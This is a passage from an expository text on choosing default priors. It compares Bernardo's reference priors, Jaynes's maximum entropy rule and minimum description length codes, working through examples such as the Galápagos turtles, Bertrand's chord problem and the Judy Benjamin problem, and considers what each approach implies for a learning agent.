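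The choice of question can greatly change the answer. Bernardo describes being asked in the Galápagos Islands whether all the turtles on an island differ in some way from those on the mainland, given that all 225 in a random sample did. Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the quantity of interest is the number of turtles that differ, every number from 0 to 10,000 gets the same prior probability, and the posterior probability that all of them differ is 2.3%. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them differ, "all" gets a prior probability of 1/2, and the posterior probability is 99.6%. Someone who decides how to put the question to a learner can therefore determine which of these answers it gives.

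### The marginalisation paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that no single default prior for a model can be safe for every question. Suppose Anna has a sample from a normal distribution and wants to know φ = μ/σ, the mean in units of the standard deviation. She uses the usual prior 1/σ. Her posterior for φ depends on the data only through t, the sum of the observations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The distribution of t depends only on φ.

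Ben knows t but has not seen the sample. Anna's answer depends on the sample only through t, so Ben should be able to reach the same answer from some prior for φ, but no such prior exists.

This cannot happen with a proper prior, because Ben could then integrate Anna's prior over σ and use the result as his prior for φ. The integral of Anna's actual prior over σ is infinite at every value of φ, so it yields no prior for φ.

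Bernardo replies that Anna used the wrong prior. The prior 1/σ is meant for questions about μ or σ, and the reference prior for φ is different. With it, Anna's posterior is the likelihood of t multiplied by 1/√(1 + φ²/2), a prior Ben can use too.

Berger is less worried by the paradox itself. His example is the correlation between two normal variables, where a widely recommended prior produces the paradox even though its intervals contain the true correlation exactly as often as they should. He adds that subjectivists face the same problem in practice. An analyst who spends three hours asking an expert about all five parameters of the model will almost certainly get different beliefs about the correlation than if they had spent all three hours on the correlation. This is a fair point about practice, but the expert could notice the conflict and resolve it with more time, whereas Anna and Ben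 would still disagree after any amount of time.

### The search for one prior for all questions

Many users want to estimate every quantity in a model at once. Berger and colleagues show why this is difficult with an example of 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The reference analysis for a single category adds half an observation to that category and half to all the others combined. It estimates the probabilities of the two occupied categories at 0.625 and 0.375, which is reasonable. But it also estimates the probability of each empty category at 0.125 when that category is the one of interest, so the 1,000 estimates add up to almost 126.

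Jeffreys's rule at least gives probabilities that add up to one, but it adds half an observation to every category, so the 998 empty categories outweigh the data and the two occupied ones together get only 0.008. The paper instead proposes using the single prior whose answers are closest, on average, to the separate reference answers. This means adding roughly 1/1,000 of an observation to each category, which gives the occupied categories about 0.50 and 0.25 and spreads the remaining quarter over the rest.

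This prior, which adds one observation in total, is also much harder for a designer to manipulate. If a designer divided the same data into a million categories, nearly all of them empty, the combined probability of the occupied categories could fall to 0.000008 under Jeffreys's rule. Under this prior, it would stay at 0.75.

However, the method does not work as a general rule. One discussant's *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) objects that the compromise depends on which quantities are on the list, so it is not really an overall prior. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in another *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, regret that the new methods bear little resemblance to the original approach, which had a clear criterion and typically a unique solution. *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) concedes that after many years of work Berger,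 Bernardo and Sun had "finally admitted" that they would not find a general solution, and it offers a list of methods to try in turn.

### Standards or beliefs

For a subjectivist, the turtle example is enough to reject the method, because what a zoologist knows about an island does not change when she asks a different question about it. Bernardo agrees, but he proposes reference priors as consensus standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of anyone's beliefs. A reference posterior is what one could conclude if prior knowledge about the quantity of interest were minimal compared with what the experiment could reveal. A scientist can compare it with her own posterior to see how much her prior opinions affected her conclusions. In Irony and Singpurwalla's 1997 interview with him, *Non-informative priors do not exist*, Bernardo said that he regards probability as personal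 belief and would not systematically bet on reference posteriors.

Berger's defence is that objectivity only makes sense relative to a frame of reference, which must include both the model and the goal of the analysis. But the turtle example supports Goldstein's complaint that automatic priors replace the scientist's question with an easier one. To choose between 2.3% and 99.6%, a zoologist needs to consider how often a trait found in 225 animals is universal on an island, which is a question about biology.

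Berger answers that subjective analysis is coherent only as an ideal. A full prior requires infinitely many exact judgements, and an expert can supply only a few rough ones, so analysts fill in the rest with convenient formulas, which often depend on the model too. He also rejects betting as a test of probabilities meant for communication. Given one measurement x of θ with a normal error, almost any objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x, although a clever opponent could exploit someone who offered bets at those odds. That defence works for a scientist who publishes a posterior and leaves decisions to readers, but not for an agent that acts on its posterior, because its actions are bets.

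*Possibilistic inferential models* makes a different criticism, based on the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorem shows that for any rule that turns data into a posterior density, there are false hypotheses to which the posterior will assign high probability with a frequency as close to 100% as you like. Some of these hypotheses are trivial, such as "θ is not in this tiny interval", but the review argues that many are not. In Stein's example, which is one of the nontrivial cases, a learner with flat priors will nearly always be almost certain that the sum of squares exceeds 200 when its true value is 100. The theorem also applies to reference posteriors. A reference prior can protect against false confidence about the quantity it was designed for, but not about other quantities.

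Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, accepts that formal priors often give excellent answers, but denies that this makes them objective descriptions of ignorance. His example is a pair of normal variables with known means and variances and an unknown correlation ρ. The sums and differences of the two variables carry all the information about ρ. If a learner sees the sums first and applies Jeffreys's rule to them, its prior is 1/(1 + ρ). If it sees the differences first, its prior is 1/(1 − ρ). Applying the rule to both together gives a third prior. The prior based on the sums gives a correlation of −0.9 nineteen times the density of 0.9, and the prior based on the differences does the reverse. Reference priors have the same problem here because there is only one regular parameter. Whoever supplies the data can therefore influence the conclusion by choosing which half to send first, unless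 the learner knows in advance what is coming.

Liu advises using a genuine prior if you have one, and otherwise reporting calibrated ranges of plausibility rather than single probabilities. An agent that followed this advice would still need a rule for choosing an action when the ranges do not favour any of the options.

### An agent with many tasks

A scientist can usually name the quantity of interest, but an agent with many tasks has no obvious one to choose, and each available choice has a drawback.

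The agent could use a different reference prior for each task, but its beliefs would then conflict, and other people could profit from that. In the example with 100 means, suppose someone offers the agent contracts that pay the square of each mean. The agent would pay about 300 for the whole set if it valued each contract by the reference prior for that mean, but would sell the same set for about 100 if it valued the total by the reference prior for the sum of the squares.

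A learning agent could avoid conflicts between priors for different quantities by using one overall prior, but somebody would have to decide which quantities that prior should serve. If the agent later took on a new task, it would have to either keep a prior that might be very bad for that task or change its beliefs without new evidence. Many agents mostly need to predict future observations, but Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that there was no clear general strategy for ordering the parameters when the aim is prediction. An agent that is unsure which model is right also needs probabilities for whole models, which reference priors do not directly supply because they are typically defined only up to a constant factor.

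The remaining option is to make the agent's reward the quantity of interest. Bernardo proposed something close to this in 1981, choosing the prior that maximises the missing utility rather than the missing information. This suits an agent better than a prior built around any one parameter, because it concentrates on what matters for the agent's decisions. But two agents with the same model and data could then disagree about the facts only because their rewards differ, and a designer could change an agent's beliefs by changing its reward.

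## Maximum entropy

Jeffreys's rule and reference priors start from a statistical model of the data. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule that starts from known facts about the distribution, such as its average. The rule selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the facts, which is meant to assume as little as possible beyond them. It gives exactly one answer for a finite list of possibilities with a known average, but for a continuous quantity it needs another prior as an input.

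### Entropy and the exponential form

The entropy of a distribution with probabilities pᵢ is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die has 2.58 bits, and a die that always lands on six has 0 bits. If we know only the list of possibilities, maximizing entropy gives the uniform distribution, as the principle of indifference does.

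Suppose we also know that some quantity, which takes the value fᵢ in case i, has the average F. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a multiple of each constraint to the function we want to maximise. Using natural logarithms, this gives

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ fᵢ − F)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero, so −log pᵢ − 1 + α + λfᵢ = 0. Solving for pᵢ gives

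pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λfᵢ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and we choose λ so that the average equals F. There is only one maximum because entropy is strictly concave. Physicists already used this exponential form for the energies of molecules, and Jaynes argued that their statistical mechanics was an application of his rule.

### The loaded die

Jaynes illustrated the rule with a die whose long-run average is 4.5, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. Maximum entropy gives the faces from one to six the probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it, and the entropy is 2.33 bits. A die that showed only fours and fives, equally often, would also average 4.5, but its entropy would be 1 bit. Choosing that distribution would mean assuming that the other four faces never appear, which does not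 follow from the average.

A counting argument supports the same answer. The number of sequences of N tosses in which the faces have frequencies pᵢ is roughly 2 to the power N × H(p), so nearly all long sequences with an average of 4.5 have frequencies close to the six numbers above. But this count gives every sequence equal weight. That makes sense for a fair die, and a long-run average of 4.5 is overwhelming evidence that the die is not fair. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of six face probabilities and then conditions on an average of 4.5, it gets probabilities of 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261 and 0.342 for faces 1 to 6, which are similar to Jaynes's but not the same.

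Applying maximum entropy to whole sequences also prevents learning, just as assigning equal probabilities to all patterns of ravens did. If the only constraint is that each toss has an expected value of 4.5, the distribution with the greatest entropy makes the tosses independent, so the probability of a six is still 0.347 after a hundred threes in a row. To learn from the tosses, we need a prior over the die's unknown face probabilities, which are continuous.

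### The base measure

For a continuous quantity, the obvious counterpart of entropy is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, but its value depends on how we parameterise the quantity. In the cube factory, maximising it gives a uniform distribution over length if we parameterise by length, and over volume if we parameterise by volume, so it doesn't resolve the original disagreement.

*Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) therefore notes that a continuous quantity requires relative entropy:

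−∫ p(x) log( p(x) / m(x) ) dx

The function m is called the base measure. If we change from length to volume, p and m change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the rule is invariant. However, maximum entropy can only adjust a prior to fit known facts, so m has to be chosen some other way. If there are no constraints, the distribution that maximises relative entropy is m itself. If we know the average of f, the maximising distribution is proportional to m(x) exp(λf(x)).

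A finite list involves the same choice, though it is easier to overlook. Ordinary entropy counts each item on the list once, so the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did for life around Sirius.

### Symmetry and random chords

Jaynes proposed deriving the base measure from the symmetries of the problem, a method he called transformation groups. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) argues that we should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If we have the same knowledge in two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. For example, someone who knows only that σ is an unknown scale has the same knowledge whether the measurements are in centimetres or inches. The only prior that keeps its form under every change of unit is 1/σ, which Jeffreys also used.

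Bertrand's paradox asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The answer is 1/2 if the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if we fix one end of the chord and choose its direction uniformly, and 1/4 if the midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

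Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto the circle. The problem does not specify the circle's size, so someone looking at a smaller circle with the same centre should get the same answer. This implies that the midpoint is within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is positive. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Uniform directions do not fit this formula, but the other two assumptions do, with q = 1 and q = 2. The problem does not specify the circle's position either. A straw that crosses two overlapping circles makes a chord in each, and the probabilities for the two circles agree only if q = 1. The answer is therefore 1/2.

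Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the prediction very closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution of straws would give different results on circles in different places, and that a person who can barely hit the circle cannot aim precisely enough to produce those differences.

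*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same symmetries can give the other two answers. Suppose we throw a dart with a straw attached and turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it landed, so symmetry requires the midpoint to be uniformly distributed over the circle's area, and the answer is 1/4. If we instead use a spinner to choose a point on the circumference and spin again to choose a direction, the answer is 1/3.

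Jaynes said that imagining straws presumably did "no violence to the problem", but that choice determined the answer. His argument correctly predicts what happens when unskilled people toss straws, but it does not establish what "random" means when nobody has described a procedure. He acknowledged that he could not solve the wine and water problem, and suggested that it might have so many symmetries that no distribution satisfies them all. In such a case, a designer who decides which symmetries to respect is choosing the base measure.

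### The consistency axioms

Entropy is not the only measure of how spread out a distribution is, so the rule also needs a reason for maximising this one. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to provide it with axioms about consistent inference:

- The information we have should lead to a single distribution.
- The result should not depend on the choice of coordinates.
- If we have separate information about two independent systems, it should not matter whether we treat them separately or together.
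- If we have separate information about different groups of cases, it should not matter whether we revise the probabilities within each group or the whole distribution at once.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising entropy, or relative entropy if there is a base measure, satisfies all four axioms. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, Johnson and Shore (1983) corrected an error in the proof. For a finite list, they needed another axiom, which states that information that already agrees with the current distribution should leave it unchanged.

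The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink made a more serious objection. According to his theorem, which *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* sets out, the axioms also allow us to maximise

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. As q approaches 1, this gives the same answer as Jaynes's rule. With q = 2, the loaded die gets 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310, so the probability of a one is less than half of what Jaynes's rule gives.

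The disagreement is about the axiom for independent systems. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) distinguishes the original axiom from a stronger version, which lets us assign independent distributions to any systems that do not overlap. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) attributes Shore and Johnson's conclusion to an assumption they made inadvertently when they applied this axiom. The physicist Steve Pressé and his collaborators defend Jaynes's entropy, arguing that the alternatives can introduce biases that the data do not justify. But *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reports that the original axioms allow Uffink's whole family of entropies.

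Jaynes's entropy is singled out by the assumption that two systems are independent unless we know otherwise. This is sensible for dice in different casinos, but a learner that assumes it for two dice from the same box learns nothing about one from a high average on the other. The assumption is therefore substantive, and a learner that has to generalise from one case to another would often be wrong to make it.

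### Maximum entropy as a safe bet

Maximum entropy can also be defended without these axioms. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities q and then sees the outcome x. The forecaster's loss is −log q(x), which is large when q(x) is small. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution satisfies certain constraints, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss. If the constraints specify averages, the best forecast is the maximum entropy distribution.

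For the die, the loss under the exponential form is log Z − λi when face i comes up. This is linear in i, so the expected loss depends only on the die's average, and it is 2.33 bits for every die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the faces follow the maximum entropy distribution, because the true probabilities minimise the expected logarithmic loss. No other forecast can therefore guarantee an expected loss as low as 2.33 bits. For example, the forecast we got with q = 2 loses an average of 2.80 bits per toss on a die that lands on one 30% of the time and on six 70% of the time.

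This guarantee does not require the forecaster to believe that the die follows the maximum entropy distribution. Logarithmic loss also corresponds to code word length, so the same distribution gives the best worst-case code. But the base measure still has to be chosen in advance, as part of the rules of the game. In the version in *Why maximize entropy?*, it is a prior probability for each outcome, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the forecast probability divided by that prior probability.

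The guarantee also holds only if the constraint is true. If the die's real average is 3.5, the forecaster loses 2.86 bits per toss, more than the 2.58 bits it would have lost by using equal probabilities. This matters when the average comes from a small sample. Ten tosses of a fair die average 4.5 or more about 4% of the time, but the rule gives the same distribution whether an average of 4.5 comes from ten tosses or ten million.

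Finally, the guarantee holds only for the logarithmic loss. Suppose an agent wins a point for correctly guessing the next face. An agent using the maximum entropy probabilities would always guess six and expect to win 35% of the time, but it would never win if the die showed only fours and fives. An agent that guessed three, four, five and six at random, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, would win at least 25% of the time on any die that averages 4.5.

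Grünwald and Dawid extend their result to other losses by defining a different entropy for each. For the guessing game, the distribution that maximises the new entropy gives a probability of 1/4 to each face from three to six and none to one or two. This distribution leads to a safe way of guessing, but it would be a bad prior for an agent that later had to estimate the probability of a one. As with Bernardo's missing utility, an agent's probabilities would depend on its reward. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, but they warn that its conflict with Bayesian updating also applies to their general version.

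### The conflict with Bayes' theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony described that conflict in 1971, and Teddy Seidenfeld developed the criticism in 1986. A version of the conflict also arises with the die. Before a learner knows anything about the average, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/3 to the next toss being a three or a four. If the learner then finds out that the average is 4.5, the probability falls to 0.28. It would fall by the same amount if the average were 2.5, and it falls for every average except 3.5.

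A learner that follows Bayes' theorem cannot expect its probability to fall like this, because its current probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the news. Bayes' theorem and maximum entropy agree only if the learner is already certain that the average is 3.5. An agent that used maximum entropy for both steps could lose money. It would pay up to 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is a three or a four, then sell the ticket back for 28 cents after hearing that the average was 4.5. The other trader needs to know only that somebody is about to announce the average.

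Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that Bayes' theorem does not apply, because the reported average is a constraint on the learner's probabilities, not an event to which the learner had assigned a probability. But Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, find it hard to justify treating information as a command to adopt certain probabilities. The reply also does not help an agent that knows an announcement is coming, since the trader can still profit from it.

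### The Judy Benjamin problem

Maximum entropy also has a version for learners that already have a prior. The learner adopts the distribution that satisfies the new constraint and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one. If the constraint is that some event has happened, this gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) tests the method on a different kind of constraint.

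Private Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. She may be in the territory of her own Blue Army or the Red Army, and each territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then radios that he does not know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area.

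Most people think this tells her nothing about whether she is in Blue territory, so the probability that she is should stay at 1/2. The method instead gives 0.117 to the Red Second Company area, 0.351 to the Red Headquarters area and 0.532 to Blue territory. This happens because the divergence includes a term for the change in probabilities within Red territory, multiplied by the probability of being there. Making Red territory slightly less probable therefore reduces the total divergence. If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue territory would have risen to 0.58. It rises whichever Red area the officer favours, so Judy could predict the increase before hearing the message.

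Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in "wishful thinking", but he also published a reply from Peter Williams. If the officer's probability rises to 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Ruling out one of four equally probable areas gives Blue territory a probability of 2/3, and the method's answer approaches this value. A rule that kept Blue territory at 1/2 until the officer's probability reached 1 would then have to jump to 2/3 or disagree with Bayes' theorem.

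Grove and Halpern avoid this dilemma by treating the message as an event. Judy has a prior over what the officer might believe, and she conditions on his reporting 3/4. If that prior is uniform, her probability of being in Blue territory stays at 1/2. They stress that the result depends on details the story leaves out, including what else the officer might have said. They also admit that there is no unique uniform prior over his beliefs, which is the same problem as in the cube factory example.

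Those missing details also explain the conflict with Williams's answer. If a search party has looked through the Red Second Company area and found nobody, Judy should raise the probability of Blue territory to 2/3. If the officer has learned that the terrain leads every patrol that strays into Red territory towards the Red Headquarters area, she should leave it at 1/2. In both cases the officer could truthfully tell her that, if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area, so no rule that uses only the content of this statement can be right in both.

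Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, keep the probability of Blue territory at 1/2 by minimising a different measure of distance between distributions. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that the example supports maximum entropy after all, and that critics of the principle misapply assumptions about independence.

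### Choosing the constraints

Even someone who accepts the rule and its base measure can steer the result by choosing which facts to supply. Suppose a die has landed on three in exactly half of a long series of tosses and on six in the other half. A reporter who knows this could truthfully tell the learner any one of these facts:

| Fact reported | Maximum entropy probability of a six |
|---|---|
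| Half of the tosses were threes | 0.10 |
| Half of the tosses were even | 0.17 |
| The average was 4.5 | 0.35 |
| Half of the tosses were sixes | 0.50 |

When a reporter chooses which fact about a die's rolls to give a learner, the choice can affect which distribution maximum entropy selects. Maximum entropy uses only the reported fact, whereas a Bayesian learner could also consider why the reporter chose it, provided its prior covered the reporter's motives. A designer who uses maximum entropy to infer a person's preferences has the same influence, because the designer decides which features of the person's behaviour the model has to match. The reporter would lose this influence if the learner insisted on all six frequencies, but only one distribution would then fit the facts, and the learner would not need maximum entropy to choose it.

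## Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as data compression. A learner that finds a regularity in its data can use it to describe the data more briefly, so under MDL the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest description. For many models this leads back to Jeffreys's prior, although MDL includes no claim about what an ignorant learner should believe. For others, including the normal distribution, it yields no result until someone limits the parameter's range or chooses where in that range the description should be shortest.

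### Codes as probabilities

A code gives each possible outcome a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. If we want to write codewords one after another without separators, no codeword may be the beginning of another. For three outcomes, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this condition, but 0, 10 and 01 do not. The condition limits how many codewords can be short. If ℓ(x) is the length of the codeword for x, Kraft's inequality states that

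Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose we produce a sequence of 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). It cannot begin with two different codewords, so the chances for all the codewords add up to at most one.

Every code corresponds to a set of probabilities, 2^(−ℓ(x)), where ℓ(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x. For any distribution Q, there is also a code with lengths −log₂ Q(x), rounded up to whole bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this code is optimal to within one bit, so we can ignore the rounding for long sequences. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time corresponds to a code that uses 0.51 bits for each head and 1.74 for each tail. With this code, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses take 881 bits, whereas recording each toss with one bit takes 1,000.

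Most sequences cannot have short codewords. Grünwald calculates in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that if the data come from a fair coin, any code chosen in advance has less than a one in a million chance of compressing them by more than 20 bits. But someone who has already seen the data can always design a code that describes them in one bit.

### Two-part codes

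The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle for time series. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that minimises the number of digits needed to write down the observed series. This determines how many parameters to use as well as their values. His code had two parts, the first describing a hypothesis H and the second describing the data D with the code that corresponds to H. The total length is

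L(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

Suppose the first part of the code states one of 32 equally spaced values for a coin's chance of heads, which takes 5 bits. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, one of these values fits almost perfectly, and the total code length is 886 bits. Stating the exact frequency would take 10 bits and barely shorten the second part. For 530 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best-fitting value saves fewer than 3 bits compared with a fair coin. That is less than the 5 bits it takes to state the value, so the shorter description treats the coin as fair.

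By Kraft's inequality, the code for hypotheses also defines a prior, P(H) = 2^(−L(H)), where L(H) is the length in bits of the code for H. The hypothesis with the shortest total description is the one with the highest posterior probability. The 32 equally spaced values of the chance amount to a uniform prior, but equal spacing in the square of the chance would amount to a different prior. A two-part code therefore has the same problem as the principle of indifference, because the prior depends on how the hypotheses are parameterized.

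Grünwald reports that for many families of models, any fixed code for hypotheses eventually leads to the true hypothesis, if it is among the candidates. For small samples, however, a hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. The eventual success also requires the code to stay fixed as the sample grows. Otherwise, a designer could reserve the codewords at each sample size for hypotheses that each predict one exact sequence, and the learner would memorise its data.

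Researchers still use two-part codes because the codes separate regularity from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses one to define how much information data contain for a learner with limited computing power. But two-part codes are wasteful because they reserve a codeword for the same data under every hypothesis and use only the shortest.

### The code with the smallest worst case

A one-part universal code avoids this waste by assigning a single codeword to each data set. It is universal in the sense that it is nearly as short as the best code in the model, whichever that turns out to be. Its excess code length is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best member of the model chosen in hindsight. If the code corresponds to the distribution q, its excess for data x is

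log₂( max P(x | θ) / q(x) )

where the maximum is over θ. No code has zero excess for all possible data, because the maximised likelihoods add up to more than one and so are not a probability distribution. In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov showed that the best solution is to divide them by their sum:

q(x) = max P(x | θ) / C, where C = Σ max P(y | θ), summed over all possible data y

The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution gives each data set a probability equal to its highest likelihood under the model divided by C, the sum of these highest likelihoods over all possible data sets. Its code length therefore exceeds that of the best-fitting parameter value by log₂ C bits for every data set. Any other distribution must give at least one data set a lower probability than NML does, and its excess there is larger than log₂ C. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case excess. It is also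 invariant to reparameterisation, because the highest likelihood is the same under any parameterisation of the model.

Take two throws of a coin. Two heads have a maximised likelihood of 1, reached when the coin always lands heads, and so do two tails, when it never does. A head and a tail in a given order have a maximised likelihood of 1/4, reached by a fair coin. The sum is 2.5, so NML gives the four sequences probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, with an excess of 1.32 bits for each. The two usual priors for a coin have a larger excess when the throws are equal and a smaller one when they are not:

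| Code | Probability of HH (same for TT) | Excess in bits | Probability of HT (same for TH) | Excess in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.400 | 1.32 | 0.100 | 1.32 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Uniform prior | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.167 | 0.58 |

A Bayesian learner could get the NML probabilities here from a prior that gives 0.3 to a coin that always lands heads, 0.3 to one that always lands tails, and 0.4 to a fair coin. A two-part code with the same weights would have an excess of 1.74 bits for two heads because it would describe them using only the always-heads coin. The Bayesian learner also counts the chance that a fair coin produced them.

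### Clarke and Barron's theorem

For a model with k parameters and n observations, Rissanen showed in 1996 that under certain conditions the excess of NML is close to

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

Here |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so the integral is the total weight of Jeffreys's prior before normalization. For a coin the integral is π, and the excess for 1,000 tosses is about 5.3 bits, compared with the 881 bits that the best code needs for 700 heads. The excess is roughly the logarithm of the number of parameter values we can distinguish using the data. For 1,000 tosses that number is about 40, which is why a grid of 32 was fine enough.

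The integral also captures differences in flexibility between models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment on Fechner's and Stevens's laws, which both relate physical intensity to perceived intensity and have two parameters each. The experimenters generated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better 67% of the time, even though the data came from Fechner's.

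Jeffreys's prior gives each distinguishable value roughly equal weight, so one might expect its code to be close to the best. The statisticians Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved a version of this in papers of 1990 and 1994. They considered the expected excess when the data come from some value of θ, compared with the code for that value. If θ stays away from the edges of its range, the worst case under Jeffreys's prior approaches the minimum that any code can achieve:

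(k/2) log₂(n/2πe) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

This is about 4.6 bits for 1,000 tosses, which is lower than the NML figure because the true value usually fits the data slightly less well than the value that fits best in hindsight.

The theorem is closely related to Bernardo's reference priors. A Bayesian code's expected excess length, averaged over its own prior, equals the amount of information the learner expects to gain from the data. The prior that maximises this amount is the hardest for a coder to face, and using it also gives the smallest worst-case excess. *Bayesimax Theory* recommends the opposite for large samples, favouring parameter values where the Fisher information is lowest, which for a coin are those near 1/2.

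Jeffreys's prior falls slightly short of the optimum on some individual sequences. If all 1,000 tosses land heads, its excess is 5.8 bits, half a bit more than that of NML, and this gap does not close as the sequence gets longer. The uniform prior does slightly better than NML on an even split, at 4.7 bits, but much worse on all heads, at 10 bits. In *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, Xie and Barron (2000) found that adding some weight at the edges of Jeffreys's prior is enough to approach the optimum for every sequence.

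Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that variants of Jeffreys's prior also reach the optimum for all exponential families, including the normal and Poisson distributions, as long as the best-fitting parameter stays inside the range. For other models, the curvature of the likelihood for the actual data can differ from the average that Jeffreys's rule uses, so Takeuchi and Barron put some of the prior's weight on distributions outside the model.

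### A guarantee without a claim about ignorance

Since code length corresponds to logarithmic loss, the code length of a sequence is the total loss of someone who forecasts its outcomes one at a time. A learner that forecasts 1,000 coin tosses with Jeffreys's prior loses at most 5.8 bits more than the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. If the learner bet at even odds, dividing its money between heads and tails in proportion to its forecast probabilities, it would end with at least 1/56 of what a bettor using the best fixed forecast had. If 700 of the tosses were heads, that bettor would have multiplied its stake by about 2¹¹⁹.

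This holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent has chosen, so the coin need not have a fixed chance of heads and the learner need not believe that it does. The argument also does not depend on whether Beta(1/2, 1/2) describes ignorance. Like Berger's simulations, it supports the prior as part of a procedure with guaranteed performance, but it does not assume that the model is true. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) studies the expected excess when the data come from outside the model. In the examples it solves, Jeffreys's prior again minimises the worst-case expected excess.

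However, the guarantee covers only the total loss. If a coin lands heads 500 times in a row and then tails 500 times, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed forecast by only 5.3 bits, because that forecast also does badly. But just before the change, the learner gives tails a probability of about one in a thousand. An agent that bet everything on heads at that point would lose it all, even though the guarantee held.

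A different measure of performance can also require a different prior. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) studies tests based on e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. For two-by-two tables, it finds that Beta priors with parameters below 1 generally do not give the best worst-case performance. This counts against Jeffreys's prior, whose parameters are both 1/2.

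### Infinite excess and luckiness

For many common models, such as a normal distribution with known standard deviation and unknown mean, C is infinite and there is no NML distribution. In this example, the mean can be set equal to any observation, however large, so the maximised likelihood is the same along the whole number line and its integral is infinite. Jeffreys's prior is improper here for the same reason.

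If we know that the average of the data lies between −K and K, the excess is finite:

log₂( 2K√n / (σ√(2π)) )

With 100 observations and K = 100σ, this is 9.6 bits, and each doubling of K adds one bit. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, find such limits unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put them. Rissanen suggested encoding K first, with shorter codewords for smaller K. That removes the fixed limit, but the code length then depends on where we put the zero of the scale.

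Grünwald and Roos prefer a luckiness function v(θ), which takes larger values where the user would like the code to be short. The NML distribution becomes

q(x) = max( P(x | θ) v(θ) ) / ∫ max( P(y | θ) v(θ) ) dy

The function v does not have to add up to one, but the integral must be finite. For a normal mean with σ = 1, we could choose v(θ) = exp(−θ²/2). With 100 observations, the excess is then 3.3 bits if the user is lucky and their average is 0, but 75 bits if the user is unlucky and it is 10. A constant v recovers the original NML and, unlike a uniform prior, stays constant when we reparameterize the model, because v is not a density.

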